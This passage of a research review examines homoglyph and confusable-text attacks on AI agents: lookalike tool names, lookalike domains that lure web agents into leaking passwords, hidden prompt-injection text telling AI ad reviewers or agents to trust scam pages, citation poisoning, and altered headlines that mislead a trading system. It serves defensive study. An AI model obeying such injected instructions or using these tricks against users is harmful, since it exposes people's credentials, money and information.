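A closer test is *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which ran 17 attacks, 15 times each, on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI with GPT-4.1, and the coding tool Cursor. A malicious tool with a nearly identical name succeeded in every run on all three products.

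This suggests that a name doesn't have to match exactly, but 15 successes out of 15 are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. Yang and colleagues also did not vary the name, description and input format separately. Given C07, the similar name may have depended heavily on the other two. The "nearly identical" name also may not have contained a homoglyph, since a small change within ASCII would fit the phrase too.

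### What this implies for a lookalike

The experiment by Anbiaee and colleagues suggests a rough range for how often models would choose a lookalike whose description and inputs match those of the legitimate tool. If a model reads the lookalike's name as the familiar one, the result should resemble C10, where four of the five models usually chose the attacker. If it reads the name as unrelated, the result should resemble C04, where only DeepSeek ever chose the attacker. Strong models usually interpret words containing a Cyrillic letter correctly, which suggests a result closer to C10. However, a model that detects the odd letter could use it as a reason to prefer the ordinary spelling, a clue that was missing in C10 because the names were identical.

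When the client matches tool names exactly, a call reaches the attacker's lookalike only if the model reproduces the Cyrillic letter. If the model writes the Latin "a" and the legitimate tool isn't connected, the server should return an "Unknown tool" error. An exact copy doesn't have this requirement, because the name in the call is the same whichever tool the model selects, and something else has to determine which server receives it. The extra requirement probably makes a lookalike less effective than an exact copy, but no published result shows by how much.

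An attacker seldom has much reason to use a homoglyph in a tool name, because an exact copy satisfies the naming rule, looks the same to a person, and has already worked in tests. A homoglyph would matter more where a client or registry refuses exact duplicates, because `get_weather` and `get_weаther` are different strings and a simple duplicate check would accept both. Enforcing the ASCII rule is easy and would stop that case, but it would not help in any of the 12 conditions in the experiment, which require binding each tool to a verified provider.

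The percentages may not carry over to everyday use. Anbiaee and colleagues tested a single task, fetching a dataset, with local test data. In practice, an agent may have dozens of tools, a client that adds server prefixes, or a screen where the user approves each call. The sample was also less varied than the number of trials suggests, since 50 trials repeated only ten requests. Other tasks and newer models could give quite different rates.

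The same design could test homoglyphs directly with a small extension. Researchers could add a lookalike as a third kind of name, between identical and unrelated, and leave the descriptions and input formats unchanged. They would need to use several lookalikes, vary the order of the tools, and record both the exact string the model wrote and the server that received the call. These records would distinguish a model that called the wrong tool from one that chose the wrong tool but "corrected" the spelling of its name and so reached the legitimate server by accident.

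## Can a lookalike address send a web agent to the wrong site?

An agent chooses tools from a list that its client supplies, but a web agent, which browses sites on a user's behalf, can usually open any address it finds. An attacker therefore doesn't need a client to accept the lookalike first, and only has to register a domain and get its address into an email, a search result or a page that the agent reads.

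### What an agent receives as an address

The software around a web agent prepares each page for the model. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, explain that it may filter the page's code into a tree or a numbered list of elements, and that it often adds a screenshot. A lookalike of example.com can therefore reach the agent in several forms:

| What reaches the agent | Can a person notice the lookalike? | Can the model notice it? |
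|---|---|---|
| Unicode text: `exаmple.com` | Hardly ever | Possibly, because the tokens differ |
| Punycode: `xn--exmple-4nf.com` | Yes, if they know what "xn--" means | Yes, from the spelling |
| Link text "example.com" with a different address behind it | Only by checking the target | Only if it receives the target |
| Screenshot of the address | No, in most fonts | No, in most fonts |

Software that compares exact strings can detect the difference in every form except the screenshot, if it has the genuine name to compare against and checks a link's target instead of its text.

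A browser's display rules don't change the text of an email or a web page, so an agent that reads an inbox may receive the Cyrillic letter itself. If the agent then opens the link in a browser, and its software reports the browser's converted address, the model receives Punycode. That is a much clearer warning, although genuine Russian and Chinese sites have Punycode addresses too.

Link text can mislead an agent without any unusual characters. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a screenshot, the current address, and a list with the role, text and control number of each element on the page. This description suggests that an agent would learn where a link led only after clicking it. A screenshot may not help either, because one that shows only the page area leaves out the address bar.

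Even a careful check of the link's target can miss the final destination. Wu and colleagues document a 2026 advertisement at the top of Google's results whose landing page redirected visitors after about a second to a fake supermarket on a different domain.

### Ten trials with one lookalike of google.com

Kong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of agents that pass messages to one another against eleven kinds of deceptive link, including a version of google.com with a Cyrillic "o". In the simplest arrangement, which they call linear, the attacker controls a "travel assistant" that recommends the link to an "auditor". The auditor rates the link's risk, and the attack fails if the rating is "high risk".

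The researchers ran this arrangement with GPT-4o-mini on three platforms for building such groups. They tried each link ten times without a defence and ten times with each of three defences, which other researchers had designed for different attacks. The auditor accepted the lookalike of google.com at these rates:

| Platform | No defence | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
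| AutoGen | 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CAMEL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

With no defence, GPT-4o-mini always accepted the link on one platform and never accepted it on another. Ten trials are enough to show that this difference is real, so the platform must have affected the model's judgement, perhaps through the instructions it gave the model. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o-mini recognises a Cyrillic letter.

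The 40% acceptance rate on AutoGen is very imprecise, because four acceptances in ten trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 69%. That range covers only the variation between repeated trials of one link, and a lookalike of another site might be accepted more or less often.

It is also unclear whether the resemblance to google.com helped. On AutoGen without a defence, the auditor accepted an ordinary misspelling of the name and the attacker's own domain, which did not imitate another site, in eight of ten trials each. It accepted the homoglyph less often, which could be chance, but these results give no evidence that a homoglyph made a link more convincing. Kong and colleagues report no acceptance rate for genuine links, so the auditor may have approved most links it received.

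The account of Defence A contradicts itself. The researchers first write that it caught every misspelling with a substituted letter but could not detect homographs. Their table shows the opposite, with acceptance rates of 100% for those misspellings and 0% for homographs. A later passage about AutoGen agrees with the table, so the earlier sentence is probably wrong.

The auditor only assessed links in these trials, and no agent opened one. A real agent might open a link it had judged suspicious or fail to open one it had judged safe. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and it did badly in the researchers' comparison. In another arrangement on MetaGPT, the eleven kinds of link succeeded in about 94% of trials with GPT-4o-mini, 51% with DeepSeek-Reasoner and 27% with Qwen-Plus.

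### Larger tests that leave out homoglyphs

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MalURLBench*, assembled 61,845 deceptive addresses and tested 12 models on a sample of them. Despite its size, the benchmark doesn't measure homoglyphs. The researchers took domains from public lists of malicious sites and left them unchanged. They varied only the parts of an address that a domain's owner can alter freely:

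- the subdomain, such as `shop` in `shop.example.com`
- the path, such as `/offers` in `example.com/offers`
- the parameter, such as `?id=7` at the end of an address

They filled these parts of the URL with reassuring phrases, such as a path describing the site as a popular food delivery service. This design keeps the domain name fixed, so it does not test homoglyph attacks, which imitate the domain name.

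The headline success rates, from 32.9% to 99.9%, also need to be read with care. When a set of phrases worked less than 10% of the time on a model, the researchers had another model rewrite it to be more effective. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the lowest rate, and its average before the rewriting was about 14%. As in the earlier study, success meant that a model accepted the address in its written answer. Most of the models are old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

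Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026), in *ClaimMirage*, tested somewhat newer models and did alter the domain name, but only with ASCII characters. They put misspelled names of 64 brands into made-up domain names and added claims such as "official" or "not-phishing". Five open-weight models from the Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss families decided whether each domain name deserved a security alert. The models saw only the domain name and, in some versions, the brand it might be imitating and that brand's official domain.

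The results varied greatly with the prompt. When the misspelled names contained no added claim, Llama 3.3 70B flagged between 15% and 100% of them, depending on the task wording and the reference information supplied. In one version of the task, Gemma 3 27B flagged 56% of the names containing a denial of danger when it had no reference. When the prompt included the brand and its official domain, it flagged all of these names and none of the 64 genuine domains. In the same version of the task, Llama flagged only 45% of the names containing a denial of danger, even with the official domain in the prompt, compared with 90% of similar names containing a neutral phrase.

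When Chiba and colleagues asked the models directly for the brands' official domains, each model gave the right answer for 54 to 61 of the 64 brands. A model can evidently know the genuine address and still not compare it with the one in front of it. The same could happen with homoglyphs, but the experiment doesn't show how a model would judge a name that looks identical to the genuine one but breaks into unusual tokens.

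Collections of real phishing messages may contain too few lookalike addresses to answer this question. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) found only five messages with non-ASCII characters in its sample, and all of those characters came from encoding errors in old email systems, so it could not assess domain names that replace a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one.

### Lookalike addresses at a login page

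*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of recent agents. The researchers gave seven models invented account details and simple tools for opening pages and submitting forms. In some cases the user supplied an address and asked the agent to log in. In others the agent only had to sort an inbox that contained a phishing email. The researchers recorded a leak when the agent submitted account details to the wrong destination, which is stronger evidence than a model's opinion about a link.

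One of the eight warning signs was a lookalike character in the address. The table compares it with a one-character misspelling and with a bare IP address, a string of numbers in place of a name. Each kind had 32 cases when the user asked for a login and 16 in the inbox setting.

| Model | Homoglyph, login requested | Misspelling, login requested | IP address, login requested | Homoglyph, inbox |
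|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38% | 38% | 38% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 44% | 44% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 9% | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22% | 19% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 75% | 94% | 31% |

When the user asked for a login, no model leaked more often to a homoglyph address than to a bare IP address, which doesn't resemble any company's name, so visual deception can't explain the result. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that agents rarely verify a destination unless something prompts them to, and that they treat a link from the user or an email as authorised. If an agent isn't checking the name, an attacker gains little by imitating it perfectly.

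Claude Sonnet 5 leaked nothing in the 32 homoglyph cases. It submitted the form in about 86% of the genuine login requests, so a general refusal to act doesn't explain the result. With only 32 cases, its true leak rate could still be as high as about 11%. The zeros in the inbox column are weaker evidence that a model can recognise phishing. Claude Opus 4.8 left 88% of the genuine requests in that setting undone, so it would have avoided most phishing pages whether or not it recognised them.

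An agent without special guidance would probably do worse than the table suggests, because the figures combine four kinds of instruction, two of which gave the agent the official domain or a tool for checking it. Across all eight warning signs, GPT-5.6-luna leaked in 83% of login cases without guidance and in 20% with either kind of help.

The homoglyph cases are an imperfect model of real attacks. The agents used a local simulator that showed them the address as text, whereas a real browser would often have converted it to Punycode. The published example also replaces the only "x" in `meadowlark-health.example`, which is in the ending, `.example`. An attacker can register a new name under .com but can't register an imitation of .com itself. If the other cases were similar, the experiment tested strange endings more than imitated names.

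No one appears to have published a test of a current agent in a real browser with domains that differ from genuine ones by a homoglyph. Existing evidence suggests that some agents would enter a password on such a site, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate how often this would happen.

### Do agents look at the address in time?

Agents in a realistic browser seem to rely mainly on a page's content. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product. Six recent models completed the harmful action in 11% to 35% of cases. When the researchers hid the address from three of the models, the rate rose by only about two percentage points. Just 3.2% of the responses that recognised a scam cited the address alone.

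This may reflect the experiment's design rather than a tendency to ignore addresses. Every scam page displayed some other warning sign before the final action, such as an impossible investment return, so the agents seldom needed the address. A lookalike site that copies a genuine login page may have no such sign. The results of Ahmed and colleagues are more relevant to such sites, because only the address differed in most of their cases. The better models often noticed the difference.

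The agents in Wu and colleagues' study were also more likely to complete the harmful action on sites whose domain was plausible for the brand they impersonated. The comparison doesn't prove that the domain caused the difference, and none of the tests isolated the effect of homoglyphs.

An agent can also recognise a deceptive address too late. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, describes a test with simulated email, browsing and password storage. One link appeared to lead to a company's document site but belonged to a different domain. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall safety score of the eight models when tested without extra guidance, opened the link, retrieved the user's password and submitted it. It correctly identified the address as a lookalike only after submitting the password. When the researchers added general security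 advice, including an instruction to examine a domain before opening it, the same model flagged the link while summarising the inbox. 1Password sells a password manager, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but it has published the scenarios and results.

Recognising the danger doesn't always stop an agent either. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, sent four models to 91 fake sites with a user's personal details. One set of instructions told the agents to pause before each submission and consider whether the site was safe. In 35.9% of the sessions where an agent then called the site suspicious, it still submitted critical data, such as a card number or password. The sites were not homoglyph imitations, but the result suggests that spotting an odd letter would not be enough to protect the user.

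Agents like these can also bypass the exact domain matching that password managers use to protect against lookalikes. In 1Password's test, the agent could read the password from the simulated vault and type it into any page.

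## Can confusable text change what an agent retrieves and cites?

Confusable text can mislead an agent through what it reads, even if the agent never enters a password. To answer a question, an agent usually runs a search, reads a few of the results, and cites some of them. Confusable text can change which documents the search returns and can stop the agent from connecting a document to the right company. It is less certain whether confusable text can also make the agent cite a false source.

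### Keyword search and embedding search

A keyword index works like the index at the back of a book. Software splits each document into words and stores, for every word, a list of the documents that contain it. Suppose a collection has two documents, and the first "a" of "warranty" in the second one is Cyrillic:

- Document 1: "warranty lasts two years"
- Document 2: "wаrranty lasts one year"

| Word in the index | Documents |
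|---|---|
| `warranty` | 1 |
| `wаrranty` (Cyrillic "а") | 2 |
| `lasts` | 1 and 2 |
| `two`, `years` | 1 |
| `one`, `year` | 2 |

Typing "warranty" into the search box returns only Document 1, while copying the word from Document 2 and pasting it in returns only Document 2.

The query "warranty lasts" matches both documents, but Document 1 ranks higher. A common formula gives each word a weight of log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. "Warranty" gets log(2/1), or about 0.69, and "lasts" gets log(2/2), which is 0, so Document 1 scores 0.69 and Document 2 scores 0. In a large collection an altered word is extremely rare, so a query that contains it strongly favours the few pages with the same spelling.

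Programs also differ in how they split text into words. *Data interference* gives an example sentence that contains an emoji and several homoglyphs. A person would count eight words in it, but one text-analysis program counted nine units and two others counted thirteen.

An embedding index stores vectors, which are lists of numbers. A model computes a vector from each document's tokens and another from the query, and the search returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) contrasts embedding search with keyword methods, which can't match meaning when the words differ. An embedding search can find a page about guarantees for someone who asked about warranties.

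Swapping in a Cyrillic letter changes the tokens and so moves the text's vector, but the other words still contribute to the vector, and how far it moves depends on the model. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, reported that embedding search was more sensitive than keyword search to variations in a query. Newer retrieval models may cope better. The results in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) are consistent with the idea that training on messy web text helps them handle typing errors. But *EmoRAG* (2025) reports that adding an emoticon can change a text's vector considerably, especially in larger models. Typing errors and emoticons are only rough substitutes for homoglyphs, so the effect of one Cyrillic letter on a current embedding search remains unclear.

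An agent's search results also depend on how the model writes the query. The model may copy a lookalike word exactly, as a person would by pasting it, or silently correct the spelling, as a person would by typing it.

### Hiding a page and surfacing a page

*Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023) tested Google, Bing and Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine that organisations can run on their own documents. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, who both worked on the study, had earlier described the Trojan Source attack on program code.

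The study considered two goals an attacker might have. The first is to hide a page from ordinary queries, which might appeal to someone who has to publish a court disclosure or a patent. The second is to surface a page when somebody searches for the altered text. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a seller who promotes a bogus drug on social media with an unusual character in its name. People who paste the name into a search engine find the seller's pages, which contain the same character. A regulator who types the name probably won't see them.

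The researchers copied articles from Simple English Wikipedia to their own site in eight versions. One was unaltered, and another replaced every character with a randomly chosen homoglyph. The rest used invisible characters, characters that reverse the order of text on screen, or control characters that delete their neighbours. They tested Google and Bing with 100 articles and Elasticsearch with the whole encyclopedia of about 224,000.

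Each article's hiding score was 1 if a search for the ordinary title did not return the altered page on the first page of results, and 0 if it did. Its surfacing score was 1 if a search for the title with the same alteration returned the altered page, and 0 if it didn't. The table shows how the average scores differed from those for unaltered text.

| Score and search engine | Homoglyphs | Zero-width joiner (invisible) | Reversed text |
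|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, Google | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Hiding, Bing | 98% | 98% | 77% |
| Hiding, Elasticsearch | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Surfacing, Google | +58% | −5% | +59% |
| Surfacing, Bing | −27% | −25% | +2% |
| Surfacing, Elasticsearch | +1% | +1% | +1% |

Homoglyphs hid nearly every page from all three search engines. Google evidently ignored the zero-width joiner, but it didn't treat homoglyphs as the letters they resemble. The hiding result is convincing because each search covered only pages with the same kind of alteration, so the right page failed to appear even with very little competition.

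The surfacing scores are harder to interpret. Google's +58% partly reflects a low starting point, since unaltered pages often failed to appear. Boucher and colleagues suspect that Google treated them as duplicates of the versions whose invisible characters it ignored, and showed only one page from each set. In Elasticsearch, pages with homoglyphs appeared about as often as unaltered ones, which would be enough for an attacker. Bing had indexed fewer pages than Google, so its scores are less reliable.

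A real attacker would also have more trouble getting altered pages into search results than this test suggests. The searches covered only the researchers' own site, so the altered pages didn't compete with the rest of the web. Even after a year of trying, the researchers hadn't gotten Google to index all of the pages.

A separate test used the open web. The researchers altered up to nine characters in each of 100 questions and measured how far the results changed:

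disruption = 1 − (results that both queries return ÷ results for the ordinary query)

With nine homoglyphs, disruption reached 77% on Google and 88% on Bing. As far as the study shows, the new results were mostly harmless. Wikipedia and ResearchGate, a network where academics share papers, appeared most often across all types of alteration. Altering a query therefore made the results worse but did not necessarily give an attacker control of them.

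#### Changed citations in chatbots

Boucher and colleagues also gave the altered titles to Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard, and used the same formula to compare the web sources the chatbots cited. Disruption from homoglyphs was 93% for Bing and 100% for Bard, compared with 27% and 23% for zero-width joiners.

The citations changed, but they did not necessarily become false. The researchers didn't test whether either chatbot would cite a page that an attacker had planted. The titles also consisted entirely of homoglyphs, which a model from 2023 may have had trouble reading. A realistic lookalike would replace only a letter or two.

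#### The proposed defences

The study proposed that a search engine could warn users about suspicious characters in a query, or could remove invisible characters from the text and replace homoglyphs with common letters. A warning beside the search box would help a person but would do little for an agent that sends queries directly to the search engine's API.

The researchers acknowledged that replacing homoglyphs is the harder part of cleaning. They cited Punycode as a precedent, but it is a poor one because it keeps lookalike names distinct.

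The researchers notified Google and Microsoft, which run the two commercial search engines, before publishing. Both companies may have changed how they handle homoglyphs since then, so these figures are evidence about 2023, and a developer can't infer from them how today's search tools behave.

### Matching a headline to a company

Even when a search returns the right document, the agent has to work out whom it concerns. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested this step with a simulated trading system, which used the news as follows:

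1. A language model matched each headline to one of ten large American companies, or labelled it "unrecognized".
2. The model scored the headline's tone from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).
3. The system averaged each company's scores over seven days and combined them with a price forecast from a separate model.
4. It then decided whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares.

In each simulated attack, the researchers took one company's headlines from a single day and replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic lookalikes. They repeated this for every company on every day it had news.

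The main experiment used FinBERT, a small model built to classify the tone of financial text. It failed to match 5,957 of the 6,012 altered headlines, or 99.1%. It also failed on about 10% of the original headlines, so the substitutions account for roughly 89 percentage points of the failure rate.

The failure mostly affected company matching. FinBERT matched eight of nine original Nvidia headlines from 1 August 2024 to the company, but none of the altered versions. Its tone scores changed much less. One went from 0.854 to 0.851, and the largest change was 0.223.

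#### Why the tone survives and the name does not

Context makes a headline's tone much easier to infer than a name. If a company's shares have "surged" to a "record", either word alone indicates good news, but usually only the name identifies the company.

The form of the answer also matters, because a match has to be one exact entry in a list, while a summary can be slightly wrong and still useful. The researchers' prompt told models to answer "unrecognized" if they had no confident match, so some of the failures may reflect caution. In the Nvidia example, every altered headline was labeled "unrecognized" rather than matched to another company. The attack made the system miss news about Nvidia, much as homoglyphs hid pages from a search engine.

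The researchers gave the same task to nine other models. The table includes five of them and FinBERT.

| Model | Original headlines matched | Altered headlines matched |
|---|---|---|
| O3 | 96.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| O3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% |

paultendo explains the difference from the contract test partly by the type of model: general-purpose models recover a name from context, while specialised financial ones don't. The table doesn't fit that explanation well. GPT-5 is a general-purpose model and lost nearly half its accuracy, so the task must matter as well.

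Rizvani and colleagues credit O3's result to its ability to reason. That can't be the whole explanation either, because O3 Pro, a version of O3 that uses more computation on each answer, lost almost six times as many percentage points. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

#### How much money did the system lose?

The study's best-known figure is a loss of 17.7 percentage points. This was the worst of roughly 4,000 simulated homoglyph attacks, and it came from altering headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. The average loss was 3.67 points, compared with a normal return of 19.22%. Altering Nvidia's headlines one day later increased the return by 4.58 points. An attacker couldn't easily tell these days apart in advance, because the substitution only makes the system miss some news. (The paper's abstract and a later survey, *AI Agent Observability in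 Finance* (2026), call these annual returns, but the simulation covered 14 months.)

Even the average loss is surprisingly large. Without any news, the system returned 7.9%, so 14 months of headlines about ten companies added about 11 percentage points. Losing one company's headlines for one day supposedly removed a third of that gain. One different trade changes how much money is available for every later trade, so the result probably depends heavily on the exact sequence of trades.

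The results for the other nine models are also odd, because the share of days on which the attack affected trading equals the drop in matching accuracy, to one decimal place, for every model. The two sets of figures may therefore not be independent measurements. The evidence that models failed to match the names is much stronger than the evidence about what those failures would cost.

The attack also requires someone to alter a headline before the system receives it. Rizvani and colleagues found that four popular tools for extracting text from web pages don't normalize Unicode by default, but normalization would not have changed the Cyrillic letters.

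Someone with that much access could simply write false news. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tests this on a trading agent and reports an average success rate of 62% across 10,000 decisions. It concludes that no filter can separate fabricated news from real news by content alone, so a system has to verify where the news came from.

### The name, the link and the document

A citation in an agent's answer looks like a single item, but it involves three things that can come from different places.

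| Part of the citation | Where it may come from | Possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The source name that the user sees | The page's title, or the model's own wording | The name belongs to another publisher |
| The link behind the name | A search result, or an address the model made up | The link is dead or leads to a copy |
| The document that shaped the answer | Whatever the agent retrieved | The answer cites a different document |

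The parts of a citation often don't match, even without an attack. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that AI search tools made up links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the share of links that didn't work ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and some models had invented all of their broken links. Citations with working links can also be inaccurate. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that 30.6% of citations distorted their sources.

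An attacker can also deliberately create a mismatch between an answer and its cited source. In *CiteShade*, Guo (2026) placed one misleading document among the genuine sources that a model received with a question. The document contained no instructions but was meant to make the model give a wrong answer and credit it to a trusted source that didn't support it. The share of wrong answers rose from 1% to 68%. The most susceptible of the six models also cited the chosen source in 84% of cases, while one never did because it produced no citations in the standard format.

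To find out which document had shaped an answer, Guo removed each one in turn and measured how much the model's probabilities for the answer changed:

citation gap = largest change from removing any document − change from removing the cited document

A gap of zero means the cited document had the most influence. In every case Guo measured, the attacker's document had the most influence and the cited source had almost none.

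This attack works because the process that picks a citation is separate from the one that determines the facts in the answer. It involved no lookalike characters, and the link leads to a genuine page on a genuine site, so checking the address for odd letters would reveal nothing.

### Would an agent cite a lookalike source?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether agents cite homoglyph imitations of known sources. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) came fairly close, with 528 manipulated sources, but its rules prohibited impersonating real institutions. The risk is therefore inferred from experiments on the separate steps.

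A false article published at a lookalike of example.com would deceive a user only if the search returned it, the agent relied on it, and the user mistook the cited name for the genuine one. Homoglyphs in the article's text would probably make the search less likely to return it, because an ordinary keyword query wouldn't match the altered words. An attacker also doesn't need homoglyphs to copy a publisher's name, since any page can print that name in ordinary letters. A lookalike would matter in the domain name, because only one party can hold example.com.

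Whether the user notices depends on what the application displays. Punycode might look suspicious, but if the citation shows only the page's title, the user doesn't see the address. Unfamiliar sources may also seem normal in AI search. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared six AI search engines with two traditional ones on 55,936 questions and found that the AI engines returned less popular domains on average.

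The closest real case involved familiar-sounding names with no unusual characters. In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites' reliability, found that chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of fake local news sites. One site was called "San Fran Chron", and another used the name of The Houston Post, a real newspaper from the last century. NewsGuard suggested that the names had fooled the chatbots. But there may have been few other pages covering the same claims, in which case a search might have returned the fake articles whatever the sites were called.

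An application could catch some mismatches by recording which documents the agent fetched and comparing the address in each citation with that record. This would expose an invented link, but a lookalike site that the agent had read would pass the check. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that studies of manipulated trading data generally don't record which documents the agent fetched for each decision.

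## What attacks on agents have been documented outside experiments?

There appears to be no public record of a homoglyph sending an agent to the wrong tool, website or source outside an experiment. However, attackers have used lookalike and invisible characters against the people and filters around AI products, and the developers of one agent have fixed a flaw involving confusable text. The table lists the closest cases, starting with attacks in use, followed by a flaw that the vendor acknowledged but nobody is known to have exploited, and then a researcher's demonstration.

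| Evidence | Case | Deceptive text | Who or what had to misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in use, July 2025 | Fake extension for the Cursor code editor | Capital "I" for lowercase "l" | People |
| Attack in use, December 2025 | Scam page with instructions for an AI ad reviewer | Cyrillic and similar letters, among many disguises | Keyword filters |
| Attack in use, February to May 2026 | Phishing emails offering business loans | Invisible characters | Email filters |
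| Attack in use, July 2026 | Fake site of the cryptocurrency service DeBank | Correct name with the wrong domain ending, plus hidden text | Agents |
| Acknowledged flaw, March 2026 | Device details in the OpenClaw assistant | Unicode confusables | Software |
| Demonstration, 2024 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Invisible characters | People |

### A fake publisher in Cursor's extension search

The security company Kaspersky investigated the theft of about $500,000 in cryptocurrency from a Russian blockchain developer who had installed a fake extension for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI (*Code highlighting with Cursor AI for $500,000*, Securelist, 2025). The extension claimed to highlight code in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, but it only downloaded malware. The malware gave the attackers the passphrases to the developer's wallets.

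The theft did not depend on a lookalike name. The first fake came from a publisher called `solidityai` and copied the description of a genuine extension. The fake appeared fourth in the search results and the genuine extension eighth, partly because the fake had been updated more recently. The developer chose the first result with many downloads.

That extension was removed from the Open VSX registry on 2 July 2025. A day later the attackers published another with the genuine extension's exact name and a publisher name that imitated the real one. The real publisher is `juanblanco` and the fake one was `juanbIanco`, with a capital "I" in place of the "l". Cursor's font draws the two letters identically. Search results showed the extensions next to each other, with 61,000 downloads for the genuine one and about two million for the fake, a number Securelist considers inflated. Kaspersky's researchers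 then got the second fake removed too. They do not report any victims who installed it.

These letters are homoglyphs in Cursor's font, but both are ASCII, so a rule against non-ASCII names would not have blocked the fake. The attack targeted people choosing an extension, and nothing in the account suggests that Cursor's model took part in the choice.

### Web pages written for agents

In December 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, described a web page that sold "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained hidden instructions for any AI system reviewing advertisements to approve the page. The attackers made 24 such attempts on the page. To disguise them, they replaced Latin letters with lookalikes from alphabets such as Cyrillic in some and inserted invisible characters in others.

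The homoglyphs hid suspicious phrases from keyword filters, a different purpose than in a lookalike address. For the attack to work, the model still had to read those phrases correctly.

Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad reviewer. It also names no affected product, so there is no vendor fix to report.

Its wider data suggest that attackers rarely use character tricks. Persuasion, such as a false claim of authority, made up 85.2% of the wording methods used to get injected instructions past a model's safeguards. The five most common methods made up about 98%, leaving roughly 2% for all others, including homoglyphs and invisible characters. Plain visible text was the most common way of placing an instruction on a page, at 37.8%.

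Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site imitating DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. The attackers registered DeBank's name under `.auction`, spelled correctly and without lookalike characters. In hidden text, they told language models that the site was the official one and instructed them to avoid the word "Auction", the only visible clue in the address.

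Zscaler, a security company, gave the fake page to 26 models in its own test agent. None accepted it when the official site was included for comparison. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake page when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied.

Zscaler also tested a second scam, a page of fake programming documentation that asked for a small payment. Four of the 26 models paid, but the money was not real and the agent had no spending limit. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but these were larger than the scam requested, so they may have come from earlier fraud. Zscaler identifies no agent outside its tests that paid or trusted either site. Its security product now detects both campaigns.

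### Flaws in OpenClaw

The clearest vendor-acknowledged flaw involving confusable text is in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that can run commands on other devices its user has paired with it. According to CVELogic's *Unicode canonicalization drift in node metadata policy classification could broaden node allowlists*, a paired device could describe its platform or device family with Unicode confusables. This description went through two checks:

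1. OpenClaw compared it with the details it had fixed for that device, and accepted it.
2. OpenClaw then used the same description to decide which commands the device could run by default. It classified the text differently at this step, and could allow more commands than intended.

Two parts of OpenClaw interpreted the same string differently, so the flaw did not depend on a person or a model misreading anything. To exploit it, an attacker would need control of a device the user had already paired. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper Handling of Unicode Encoding in OpenClaw* (2026) rates the risk as low and lists no public exploit.

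OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.1. They made the handling of confusables stricter and gave unrecognised platforms a cautious set of default commands that excludes running programs. The second change is probably more durable, because it still helps if the first misses a character. The advisory doesn't list the characters involved, so it's unclear whether they were letters from another script.

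Three other OpenClaw advisories from 2026 resemble lookalike attacks but involve no homoglyphs:

- **Approvals.** GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) records that the program OpenClaw ran could differ from the one a person had seen and approved. The record links to a change in OpenClaw's code.
- **Website names.** Under Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a medium-severity entry, an address could avoid a blocklist because OpenClaw treated two spellings of the same host name as different. This is the reverse of a homoglyph attack.
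- **Contacts.** OSV's *Duplicate Advisory* (2026) concerns a list of approved contacts on the messaging service Zalo. The list could rely on display names, which can change, so someone could presumably have copied an approved name exactly. Version 2026.5.3 fixed this.

### Invisible characters and prompt injection

A person can approve a message that contains invisible characters without seeing everything a model will read. One block of Unicode contains an invisible counterpart for each printable ASCII character, which lets an attacker hide whole sentences. An assistant that receives the raw text may decode a hidden sentence and follow it as an instruction. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling.

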